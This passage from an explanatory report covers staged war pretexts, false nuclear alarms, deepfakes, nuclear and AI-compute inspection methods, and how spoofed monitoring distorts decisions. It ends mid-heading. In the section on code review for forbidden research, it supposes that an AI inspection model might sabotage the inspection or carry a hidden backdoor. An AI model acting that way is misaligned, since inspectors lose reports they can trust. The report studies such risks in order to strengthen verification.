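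In this case outsiders deceived the intelligence agencies, which then gave leaders far too confident a picture. It's less clear how much the leaders' wishes contributed to the errors. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) complained that the official commission on the failure had left open whether White House pressure caused them. The Niger papers were exposed as forgeries 13 days before the invasion, and it went ahead anyway, so they were probably not essential to the decision. Nobody publicly exposed Curveball before the invasion, so we can't judge the importance of his claims in the same way.

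| Case | Who knew or doubted before the attack | When the public could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Gleiwitz | Hitler and the SS | 1945, from Naujocks |
| Gulf of Tonkin | Herrick, the pilots and some analysts | Gradually, from the late 1960s |
| Niger papers | State Department analysts, then the IAEA | 13 days before the invasion |
| Curveball | CIA officers and foreign intelligence services | After the invasion |

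In every case there were ways to question the evidence, but leaders either didn't want it questioned or didn't hear from the people questioning it. An outside forger, such as whoever faked the voyage of HMS *Defender*, would therefore be most likely to fool a government that is already looking for a reason to fight.

### The American warnings of February 2022

On February 3, 2022, three weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, the US government tried to expose a Russian pretext for war before Russia could use it. State Department spokesman Ned Price told reporters that Russia was planning to fake an attack by Ukrainian forces (State Department, 2022). One option, he said, was a film with staged explosions, corpses and actors playing mourners. Officials also claimed that Russian military intelligence was involved and that the Kremlin intended to accuse Ukraine of genocide against Russian speakers,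 according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *U.S. warns Russia may use fake video as pretext*.

Michigan Public's *U.S. says Russia is planning a staged attack in Ukraine* (2022) reports that Price hoped publicity would deter Russia from going ahead. But he published no footage, intercept or document, and Axios' *U.S. accuses Russia of planning "staged" video as pretext for Ukraine attack* (2022) notes that he repeatedly refused reporters' requests for evidence. Officials said they had to protect their sources. An Associated Press reporter told Price that he was entering "Alex Jones territory", a reference to the American conspiracy theorist. Journalists who remembered Iraq had good reason to ask for evidence.

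Better evidence came from the separatists whom Russia backed in eastern Ukraine. On February 18, their leaders in Donetsk and Luhansk posted videos on Telegram, a messaging app, ordering civilians to evacuate to Russia because, they said, a Ukrainian attack was imminent. Aric Toler of Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public sources, checked the videos' metadata, the information stored with a recording. Meduza's *Metadata reveals that DNR and LNR leaders recorded evacuation announcements* (2022) reports his finding that both leaders had recorded their announcements on February 16, although the Donetsk leader, Denis Pushilin, says "today, February 18" in his.

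Axios' *Metadata shows pro-Russian separatists filmed evacuation video days earlier* (2022) confirmed the dates, and RFE/RL's Russian service found the same in its own analysis. People can alter metadata, but the separatists had no reason to make their own announcement look prearranged. The dates show that Pushilin wasn't responding to an emergency that arose on the 18th, but they don't show that Moscow wrote the script or that no shells were falling.

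Also on February 18, the separatists released a video supposedly from the body camera of a Polish-speaking saboteur. According to InPublishing, it showed an attempt to blow up a canister of chlorine at a sewage plant. Bellingcat's *How Online Investigators Proved Video of Ukrainian Soldiers Harassing Woman was Staged* (2023) reports that the group debunked two such videos two days before the invasion, including one about saboteurs and chlorine tanks.

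The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *The U.S. Warning of a Fake Russian Video Isn't Alex Jones Territory* argued at the time that naming the plan made it harder for Moscow to offer a credible justification for an invasion. That seems right, since reporters who had heard the warning were ready to examine whatever the separatists posted. It's much harder to say whether the warning stopped the atrocity film, because outsiders can't tell whether it led Russia to drop a real plan or was mistaken about an option that never got beyond discussion.

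The invasion went ahead because exposure removed a possible excuse but not Russia's reasons for attacking or the troops it had assembled. On February 24, Putin accused Ukraine of genocide anyway, without a film to support the claim. Early disclosure can stop a war only if the attacker needs people to believe its story. It can also affect what other governments do once the war has begun, but the evidence from February 2022 doesn't measure that effect.

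### The training scenario on the warning screens, 1979

A pretext for war has to persuade an audience, but a false missile warning can put pressure on a leader who doesn't want war. On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. A technician had mistakenly put a training tape into a computer, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. The system automatically sent the simulated attack to other command centres.

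This is the nearest precedent for synthetic data in a warning system, because the military had designed the scenario to resemble a real attack and NORAD's staff could not immediately tell the difference. Twelve days later, William Odom, a military aide in the White House, forwarded a detailed explanation by Defense Secretary Harold Brown. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, includes Brown's account of what happened:

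1. The false attack appeared on NORAD's display, and the staff began their alert procedures.
2. In less than a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at the bomber and missile command in Nebraska noticed things that didn't fit. The early-warning satellites were working normally but had seen no launches. NORAD's display showed over 200 missiles from submarines, while the radars that should have detected them showed none.
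3. Officers held an emergency conference to assess the threat and judged it false less than six minutes after the first alert. They did not need to call the higher-level conference that would have included the president.

The check worked because the false data had entered a computer downstream of the sensors. The satellites and radars also reported directly to the other command centres, so one corrupted computer couldn't change everything that officers saw.

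Brown ran the department responsible for the system and had an interest in reassuring the president. He wrote that the alarm had not activated any nuclear forces, though fighters and an airborne command post took off. Kimball (2019), who heads the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. The National Security Archive gives a worse version, in which NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. Brown's memo is the most detailed of these accounts and the closest to the event. The disagreement still matters, because a missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive in perhaps ten minutes, and six minutes is already a large part of that time.

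Brown told Carter that new procedures for connecting the test computer had ruled out a repeat, but they did not prevent other kinds of failure. Three more malfunctions set off the warning system within months, and on June 3, 1980, NORAD's computers reported 2,200 missiles, according to Kimball. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of documents from the National Security Archive, records that Brown later told Carter to be prepared for another false alert, though he trusted "human safeguards" to prevent a crisis.

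The false warning at NORAD in November 1979 was an accident. A rival with access to the system who wanted to fake an attack would also try to corrupt the satellite and radar data, or cut the lines that carried them. It would also send the false warning when tensions were high. The Union of Concerned Scientists points out that relations between Washington and Moscow were calm enough in November 1979 for officers to be sceptical from the start.

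### Could a deepfake start a nuclear war?

Erin Dumbacher argued in Foreign Affairs in December 2025 that AI creates new ways for a leader to receive a false warning. One risk is that an AI model used inside the military could report a pattern that isn't there. Detector Media's *Deepfakes and the Nuclear Threat* summarises her other concern, that convincing fake video, images and audio could combine with automated warning to cause a fatal mistake at a critical moment. Dumbacher wants humans to stay in control of nuclear early-warning systems in every nuclear-armed state.

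Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, describes a slower process in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). In his three hypothetical scenarios, AI distorts what leaders believe, contaminates intelligence and confuses the signals nuclear states use to show their intentions. The Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026) attributes the danger to the combined effect of many fakes, which give analysts too much to check, leave leaders less time and play on their biases.

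These worries are based on real incidents. Someone imitated the voice of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio to try to get information from other officials, according to the Lowy Institute's *Deepfakes and nuclear weapons*. In the same issue of the *Bulletin*, Polina Sinovets argues that Russia's false claims in October 2022 about a Ukrainian "dirty bomb", a device that scatters radioactive material, risked a war between Russia and NATO. Western governments rejected the claims, so the episode is evidence that a nuclear state will spread disinformation in a crisis, but not that its rivals will believe it.

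The best reply to Dumbacher and Lin is that leaders don't decide whether missiles are in the air by watching videos. A fake speech in which Putin announces a launch can't make an infrared satellite detect one. In 1979, a training tape produced a far more convincing false attack inside NORAD's own warning system, and the alarm lasted six minutes. That case also suggests that human control alone isn't enough, because the people at NORAD couldn't at first tell that the attack was false and needed data from sensors the tape had not affected.

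But a deepfake could do harm without interfering with any sensor, by making a false alarm easier to believe. Suppose a warning system detects 99 percent of real attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 periods without one. A second, independent sensor performs equally well. The table shows how likely a leader should consider an attack given the sensor readings, both on a calm day and on a day when a convincing fake has already persuaded the leader that the chance of attack is 1 percent. The figures are invented for illustration.

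| | Before any alarm | After the alarm | After the second sensor shows nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm day | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Day of the fake | 1 in 100 | 91% | 9% |

On the calm day, the leader should assume that the alarm is false. On the other day, the same alarm makes an attack look almost certain. Even if a second sensor detects nothing, the chance of a nuclear attack is still 9 percent, which is very high. The forger would still need the system to malfunction while the fake is circulating, which would take luck unless the forger could also cause the malfunction. A leader whose forces could survive a first strike would have less reason to act on a 9 percent chance.

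Researchers could measure this effect with a war game in which two groups of players receive the same ambiguous alarm, but only one group sees a fake speech beforehand. If that group chose to launch more often, the speech would be the likely cause. The result still might not predict how real leaders would act, because players know that nobody will die if they get it wrong.

### Asking the other side

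A leader who suspects a fake can also ask the government it seems to come from. Axios reported that after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. If a video of a Chinese general ordering an attack appeared, American officials could use such a channel to ask whether it was real.

American officials would learn little from a denial alone, because China would also deny an attack it was really preparing. Chinese officials could help more by pointing to evidence that the United States could check for itself, such as ships still in port. If a third party had made the video, both governments would have a strong interest in finding that out. They would also need a way to confirm who was on the line, since someone has already cloned Rubio's voice.

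A state that receives a false warning may also have to explain its response to its rivals. After the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, the Soviet Union complained to Washington. Soviet officers who saw American fighters and an emergency command plane take off would not have known that a training tape was responsible, and they could have mistaken the response for preparations for an American attack.

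## Inspection systems designed for a host that cheats

Nuclear inspectors have worked for decades in countries whose governments may be lying to them. The host owns the building, employs the staff and often stores the inspectors' equipment between visits, so inspection designers have to assume that the host will tamper with whatever it can reach. Researchers who want to verify limits on AI development now borrow many of the inspectors' methods.

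In the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, and the two looked the same from outside. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons from their warheads. It is much harder for a host to imitate another missile's neutrons than to repaint a missile.

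### Seals, signed readings and shared equipment

The IAEA's inspectors can't stand beside every container of uranium or plutonium, so they leave seals. A common type is a wire that runs through the lid and ends in a small metal cap. The inside of the cap has unique markings, which the agency records beforehand. On a later visit an inspector removes the cap and compares the markings with the record. The host can still open the container, but it would have to replace the cap with an exact copy to hide that it had done so.

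Cameras and radiation detectors that run between inspectors' visits can sign their data. Each device uses a secret key, kept inside a sealed case, to calculate a short code, called a signature, from each reading. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if someone has changed the reading. The device also needs to sign the time or a running number with each reading. Otherwise a host could replay old readings, which still have valid signatures, as Stuxnet replayed old readings at Natanz.

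Both sides also need to trust the instruments. Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* describes two checks. Before agreeing to an instrument, the host checks that it won't reveal secrets. At the start of every inspection, the inspectors check that it works as designed, because the host has probably had it in storage. It helps if the host has to supply several identical instruments and the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take home and test, because the host then can't know whether an instrument it has tampered with will be used or tested.

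Signatures depend on mathematics that is hard to break. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer US "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics, don't have these weaknesses. The Financial Times reported that the findings don't break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

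Neither company mentioned monitoring equipment, and outsiders can't tell whether any inspection device uses an affected algorithm. If one does, a rival that discovered the weakness might be able to forge the device's signatures. Replacing the algorithm could take a while, because the host and the inspectors would both have to check the device again. Readings that inspectors had already copied to their own offices would still be good evidence.

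### Inspecting a warhead without learning its design

Nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia have limited deployed weapons, which inspectors can tally by counting missile silos, submarines and bombers. A treaty that also covered warheads in storage would need a way to check that a closed container holds a real warhead. A radiation measurement can do this, but it would also reveal secrets of the warhead's design.

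The older solution is an information barrier, a computer that analyses the measurement and shows only a green or a red light. The host could rig it to show green, and the inspector could hide something in it that records the design. The two sides can limit the measurement to a few agreed properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, but then the host knows exactly what a fake has to imitate.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way to avoid recording the secret at all, first at a 2012 conference and then in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (*Nature*, 2014). A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In their example, Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags contain the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she secretly picks a random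 number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each of the last two buckets, and Bob counts the totals. If the totals match, the bags almost certainly matched too. Bob still can't work out how many marbles were in the bags, because he doesn't know how many were already in the buckets.

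With warheads, bubbles take the place of marbles. The detectors are glass tubes of gel in which passing neutrons leave visible bubbles, so they need no electronics that either side could tamper with. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, describe an inspection roughly like this (the bubble counts in step 2 are only an illustration):

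1. The inspectors choose a reference warhead that they have reason to trust, for example one from a deployed missile.
2. In private, the host measures how neutrons pass through a genuine warhead and prepares sets of detectors with the opposite pattern. Where the warhead would produce 300 bubbles, the host creates 900 in advance. Where it would produce 800, the host creates 400.
3. The host hands over one prepared set for each item, and the inspector decides at random which set goes with which item, including the reference warhead.
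4. A neutron beam passes through each item into its detectors. If the item is genuine, every detector ends up with about 1,200 bubbles, as if nothing had been in the way. The inspector can count them all, because an even result says nothing about the design.

The random choice in step 3 catches a cheating host. A fake would pass if it got detectors prepared to match it, but the host can't control which detectors the fake gets. With one reference warhead and one fake, the inspector has a 50 percent chance of mismatching the detectors and exposing the fake. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 95 percent after five rounds.

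Real measurements are noisy, so a mismatch can also go unnoticed. Philippe and colleagues calculate that the host's best chance of escaping in one round is at most

1/n + β × (1 − 1/n)

where n is the number of items, including the reference, and β is the chance that a mismatch passes the test. Suppose there are ten items, nine of them fake, and β is 10 percent. The host escapes 10 percent of the time because the inspector happens to give the reference warhead the one set prepared for it, and another 9 percent because nobody notices the mismatch. That makes 19 percent in total, and less than 4 percent if the inspector repeats the test once.

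### The test with metal cubes

Philippe and colleagues tested the method in Princeton on covered patterns of steel and aluminium cubes, each about 5 cm wide. They sent the beam through from a single angle and counted the bubbles in seven detectors. They repeated each measurement ten times and added up the counts. A genuine item should have produced a total of 1,191 bubbles per detector.

| Item under the cover | Chance that a genuine item would deviate at least this much |
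|---|---|
| Same pattern as the reference | 47% |
| Pattern swapped left to right | Practically zero |
| One steel cube added | Practically zero |
| One steel cube removed | Practically zero |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 1.3% |

The test easily caught three of the four fakes. The aluminium fake passes if the two sides reject only results that a genuine item would produce less than 1 percent of the time. With a 5 percent limit, they catch it but also reject 1 genuine item in 20. Counting more bubbles or repeating the test would reduce both errors.

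The experiment shows that the physics works on simple objects. It used no nuclear material, and the researchers made the fakes themselves, so it is weak evidence of what a weapons laboratory could get past the detectors. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*, by Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, proposes another physical proof system. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) reports simulations of a version that uses slower neutrons to examine the warhead's nuclear material.

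Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues reviewed the proposal for Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons lab. Their paper, *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, points out that the method only proves that the items match each other. If the inspectors have no warhead they can trust, all the items could be identical empty containers. Someone therefore has to guard the reference warhead between inspections, which raises the usual problem of whether the seals can be trusted.

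A failed test can also reveal secrets. If a genuine warhead is slightly out of position, its edges show up in the bubble counts. If the beam never comes on, the inspector sees the host's prepared pattern and can infer the design from it. This discourages cheating, since a host that substitutes a fake risks exposing part of the real design. But an honest host runs the same risk whenever something goes wrong. One remedy Marleau and colleagues suggest is to mix up the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles, so that nobody can tell which part of the warhead each count came from.

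A host might sometimes want to fail a test. Saddam Hussein said he had wanted his neighbours to believe he had nuclear weapons, and a state in his position could fail deliberately to keep others unsure whether it has them.

### Staged scenes and silent stations

Signed readings don't protect inspectors against staged scenes or decoys such as inflatable tanks. If the host has moved its missiles next door, a camera in the storage hall will sign an authentic picture of an empty floor, so inspectors need an independent source or the right to inspect next door.

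A host can also stop sending data. On August 8, 2019, an explosion at a Russian military test site near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed five employees of the state nuclear company. *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) reports that radiation rose afterwards and that independent analysts thought Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

Russia hosts seven stations that sample the air for radioactive particles, part of a worldwide network that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs to detect nuclear explosions. The Moscow Times' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (2019) notes that Russia operates the stations on its territory. Two of them went silent on August 10 and two more on August 13, according to Finnegan's *Russia says it doesn't have to share data on nuclear blast*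 (2019). Webb's figures imply that a fifth did too, since only two of the seven were sending data by August 13. Two of the silent stations were back by August 20.

Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations had communication and network problems. A deputy foreign minister also said sending the data was "strictly voluntary". He had a legal argument, because the treaty has never entered into force and the network operates only provisionally (University of Vienna, 2019).

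Pollack (2019), in *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures*, cites a calculation by the scientist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress that five stations were extraordinarily unlikely to go quiet independently within days of each other. But the calculation doesn't cover the network problem that Russia claimed, since one fault in a shared network could silence several stations at once. The timing, just after an accident that Russia didn't want to discuss, is still a good reason to suspect that someone switched the stations off.

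The silence didn't hide the accident. Analysts had identified the probable weapon from satellite images and the tracks of a ship that carries nuclear cargo, neither of which depended on the stations. Russia's weather service later listed four radioactive isotopes from the nearby city of Severodvinsk that confirmed nuclear fission. According to Pollack, the list wasn't enough to determine much more about the engine, so Russia may have hidden details that the stations would have recorded.

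A treaty can treat missing data as a violation in itself, whatever the host was hiding, so that the host gains little by cutting the connection. But a storm or a third party's cyberattack could also cut it, so the rule would need a deadline for repairs and a right to visit the site.

### AI in nuclear and biological inspections

The IAEA has been developing machine learning to help inspectors review surveillance footage, most of which shows nothing of interest. The agency also systematically collects and analyses scientific publications as part of its inspection work (Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*).

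There is no public case of a host fooling such a model, but a host has advantages that the researchers in the Mojave Desert lacked. The inspectors' camera is in the host's building, at a fixed distance and angle, so the host can study the view for years. If the model learns what is normal from past footage of the same building, the host also controls much of what it learns. Random checks of unflagged footage would help too, as would comparing the footage with seals and radiation readings.

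Compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention is harder to verify because the convention has no inspectors. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to build an AI verification system for the convention, but he did not explain how it would work. Laboratories use much of the same equipment for vaccines and for weapons, so such a system would probably have to rely on publications, purchase records and official declarations. The host writes many of these itself, so a model might find them consistent only because the host had been careful to make them match.

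### Checking limits on AI development

Several groups have proposed treaties that would limit how much computing a state or company may use to train AI, or ban some kinds of AI research. They focus on computing because the most capable models need thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to monitor than research. No instrument can distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one as simply as the neutron detector distinguished an SS-20 from an SS-25, so the proposals combine several kinds of evidence.

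| Evidence | What a cheating state would have to falsify | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Production, sales or shipping records | Factory inspections, satellite images of a large data centre |
| On-chip reporting | The chip's activity log or its design | Tests of randomly chosen chips, power meters outside the chip |
| Workload checks | The account of what the chips computed | Re-running a sample of the work, staff who know the truth |
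| Inspections | What the inspectors see on the day | Chip records, whistleblowers, a visit at short notice |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | The testimony of everyone who knows | Power, network or purchase records that contradict it |

Chip records would track every AI chip from the factory to a data centre. This is practical because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them. Chips that buyers already have are harder to account for. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for.

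Satellites can help find secret data centres. A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s (a common AI chip from Nvidia) uses about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building. In one test, a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all the smaller ones in its sample. A hundred such chips fit in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state is actively hiding its chips, inspectors can't rule out a secret facility with 10,000 to 100,000 of them. The lower figure comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller facilities.

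On-chip reporting would let each chip keep its own record. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie et al., 2025) proposes a separate processor that collects receipts for the work a chip has done and turns them into a simple statement for inspectors, without revealing the model or the data. The paper acknowledges open problems, such as how to tell whether what a company calls training data is really the product of undeclared computing.

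The record is only as trustworthy as the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) proposes that international inspectors examine the chip designs for hidden ways around the controls, then test a few randomly selected chips to confirm that the factory followed the design. Testing a random sample is the same idea as letting nuclear inspectors take home one of several identical instruments.

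Workload checks compare what a data centre claims to have done with evidence from outside the chips. Inspectors could record the data passing between chips, measure power use, or repeat part of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on hidden computing, but a much tighter one if inspectors can also re-run the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic at the link between a data centre and the outside world. It addresses much the same problem as the warhead method, since neither side trusts a processor that the other could have rigged.

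*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections of data centres as deployable now, though they take a lot of staff and can't provide continuous monitoring. Experts consider the strictest form not yet feasible. It would include destructive tests of hardware samples and continuous monitoring for deliberate deception. Surprise visits have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state. According to Scher, no member has ever used this right, so nobody knows how well it would work against a host that resists.

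Whistleblowers can reveal a secret project that no meter is connected to. Scher suggests asylum for them and their families, and financial rewards like those of the US securities regulator, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Large rewards could also attract fabricators like Curveball.

A secret project may also need fewer people as AI systems do more of the research, leaving fewer who could report it. Some projects also need few chips. Scher cites a study of the research ideas behind two leading language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that researchers had developed about half of these ideas with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Testing whether such ideas work in a large model usually takes far more chips, which makes that stage easier to detect.

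Scher proposes catching forbidden research at known companies by having an AI model review their code. The model would report only possible violations, so that human inspectors wouldn't see trade secrets. The inspectors would have to make sure that the company submits all its code. They would also have to trust the model, but someone could trick it with specially written code, or it might try to sabotage the inspection itself. The tests described earlier might also miss a backdoor in the model.

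### How independent is the evidence?

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They think each could eventually verify compliance on its own. But they expect states will be able to get around the three technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. The layers that rely on people could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a loyal and disciplined staff.

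Some of the layers also share weaknesses. Network taps, power meters and re-runs only cover data centres that the inspectors know about, so a secret site could escape all three. Several layers would probably rely on the same kinds of cryptography to sign records, so one flaw could affect them all. Human sources don't depend on cryptography, so a state that forges its chips' logs still has to persuade its engineers to keep quiet.

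*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that the suspicion of tampering may be enough to undermine an agreement, even if nobody has corrupted the monitoring. As a last resort, states could switch off or disconnect their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. Inspectors can easily verify that a chip has no power, but its owner also loses all its legitimate uses, so states would have to give up far more to keep such an agreement.

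### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Without an agreement, states might try to restrain each other by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that any major power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let it gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every field. The sabotage could include cyberattacks or even missile strikes on data centres. If every state expects this, none has much reason to race ahead. The paper calls the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

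Mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation after a nuclear attack, and such an attack is hard to miss. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state has to act before its rival succeeds, on evidence about work inside guarded buildings. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), this kind of deterrence requires clear red lines that states can monitor, and the ability and will to carry out the threat. Security at AI projects also has to be strong enough to stop terrorists or criminals from stealing the models, yet weak enough for rival states to see each other's progress and sabotage it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identifies another key assumption, that there is a level of AI progress that outsiders can recognise and interrupt in time.

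Recognising a rival's progress towards superintelligence may be hard even if nobody lies. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how American officials could see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and conclude that it was racing towards superintelligence. They could also miss a real breakthrough that came from better algorithms and left no trace in chip purchases. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many American officials and developers in January 2025 with a model that had cost much less than its American rivals.

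MAIM also gives states strong reasons to corrupt this intelligence. A state close to a breakthrough would want to look behind so that nobody sabotaged its project, and AI Frontiers expects such disinformation. A third country could plant forged test results that made one rival look dangerously close to success, hoping the other would attack it. A state far behind might exaggerate its progress to gain bargaining power, but end up provoking an attack on a project that posed no threat.

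When treaty inspectors get a doubtful reading, they can ask for another measurement. A state that relies on spying has no such right, and it may fear that waiting is more dangerous than acting on poor evidence. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics of MAIM that powerful states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could turn this impulse into stable deterrence. This is a good reply to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't solve the problem of false evidence. The original proposal does include communication and verification between rivals, which would give a state some way to check an alarming report before acting on it.

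Sabotage can also be hard to identify. Training runs often fail for ordinary technical reasons, and a state that corrupted a rival's run would probably try to disguise the damage as one of these failures. A state that expects sabotage could then mistake a software bug for an attack and retaliate against an innocent rival.

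## When corruptible monitoring is worse than none

An engineer who expects software bugs and a general who expects sabotage can look at the same failed training run and reach opposite conclusions, and neither of them has to be reasoning badly. O'Neill makes this point about treaties. What an observer should believe after seeing the evidence depends on how strong the evidence is and on how likely a violation seemed beforehand. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, combines the two:

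odds of a violation after an alarm = odds before the alarm × (hit rate ÷ false alarm rate)

Suppose a state thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the host is violating an agreement, so the odds are 1 to 19. Its monitor has a hit rate of 90 percent and a false alarm rate of 5 percent. An alarm is therefore 18 times as likely with a violation as without one, so it raises the odds to 18 to 19, a probability of about 49 percent. A clean reading, in which the monitor stays silent, occurs 10 percent of the time when there is a violation and 95 percent of the time when there isn't, so it lowers the probability of a violation to about 0.6 percent.

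The table covers 2,000 such hypothetical cases, 100 of them with a violation. The host's spoofing halves the hit rate to 45 percent in the second row. Fakes from a third party raise the false alarm rate to 25 percent in the row below.

| Monitor | True alarms | False alarms | Chance of a violation after an alarm | Missed violations | Correct clean readings | Chance of a violation after a clean reading |
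|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works as tested | 90 | 95 | 49% | 10 | 1,805 | 0.6% |
| Host spoofs it | 45 | 95 | 32% | 55 | 1,805 | 3% |
| Third party plants fakes | 90 | 475 | 16% | 10 | 1,425 | 0.7% |

A state that knows about the manipulation still learns something from the monitor. With the spoofed monitor, a clean reading lowers the estimated chance of a violation from 5 to 3 percent. With the fakes, an alarm still triples the initial 5 percent estimate. The monitor becomes worthless only if it raises alarms as often at clean sites as at sites with violations, so the host would have to cut the hit rate to 5 percent.

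A state that doesn't know its monitoring has been corrupted keeps using the figures in the top row. It takes a clean reading to mean a 0.6 percent chance of cheating when the real chance is five times as high, or an alarm to mean a 49 percent chance when the real chance is 16 percent.

Rating a monitor by its hit rate alone would hide the problem of false alarms. O'Neill describes US intelligence agencies using such a rating in 1979, with a hit rate of 90 percent or more counting as "high confidence" and 10 to 50 percent as "low". On that scale, the host's spoofing would move this monitor from high to low, but the third party's fakes wouldn't change its rating, even though 475 of the 565 alarms would be false.

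### What it costs not to know

How the mistaken state uses the readings determines whether it is worse off than it would be with no monitor. Suppose it loses 1 unit by keeping its defences up, and 100 units if the host cheats while they are down. It should keep them up whenever the chance of a violation is above 1 percent.

| In 2,000 cases | Times the state keeps its defences | Violations that find it undefended | Total cost |
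|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Monitor works as tested | 185 | 10 | 1,185 |
| Host spoofs it, and the state knows | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Host spoofs it, and the state doesn't know | 140 | 55 | 5,640 |

The state that knows about the spoofing keeps its defences, just as it would with no monitor, so the monitor neither helps nor harms it. The unsuspecting state stands down after every clean reading, and its costs are nearly three times what they would be with no monitor. The host could do harm without halving the hit rate, since with these costs the unsuspecting state would be better off with no monitor whenever the hit rate is below about 82 percent.

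The state doesn't need to know exactly how good the host's spoofing is. If it thinks there is a 25 percent chance that a cheating host has halved the hit rate, it should conclude that a clean result leaves a 1.2 percent chance of a violation, and keep its defences.

The third party's fakes do much less damage here, because the state reacts to an alarm only by keeping its defences up. Its total cost is 1,565, which is still less than with no monitor. The fakes become dangerous if the state reacts by attacking. Take a state that would strike if it thought a violation was more than 40 percent likely. With no monitor, it never strikes. If it knows about the fakes, it doesn't strike either. If it doesn't know, it strikes after all 565 alarms, and 475 of its targets are innocent. (Even the uncorrupted monitor would lead this state to hit 95 innocent targets, so its threshold is a problem in itself.)

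### The case that information can't hurt

In a "game against Nature", meaning a decision in which no rival reacts, adding noise to an observation can't improve the expected result for someone who reasons by Bayes' rule. The statistician David Blackwell proved this and called adding the noise "garbling". *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) explains his theorem, which supports the view that more information is always better in such decisions.

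The spoofed monitor is a garbled version of the working one. A monitor that signals at random is more garbled still, and it is no more useful than no monitor. The spoofed monitor is between the two, so a lone decision-maker who knows its error rates can't do worse with it than without it. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* (2020) gives the intuitive reason that a decision-maker can always ignore the information. When there are only two possibilities, such as violation and compliance, the rates of false alarms and misses are enough to compare two monitors, as Blackwell (1953) showed in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*.

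The theorem doesn't apply to the unsuspecting state in the example because that state is mistaken about its monitoring system's error rates. States also rarely make these decisions in isolation, since a rival may change its plans when it learns what a state can see.

### Rivals who react

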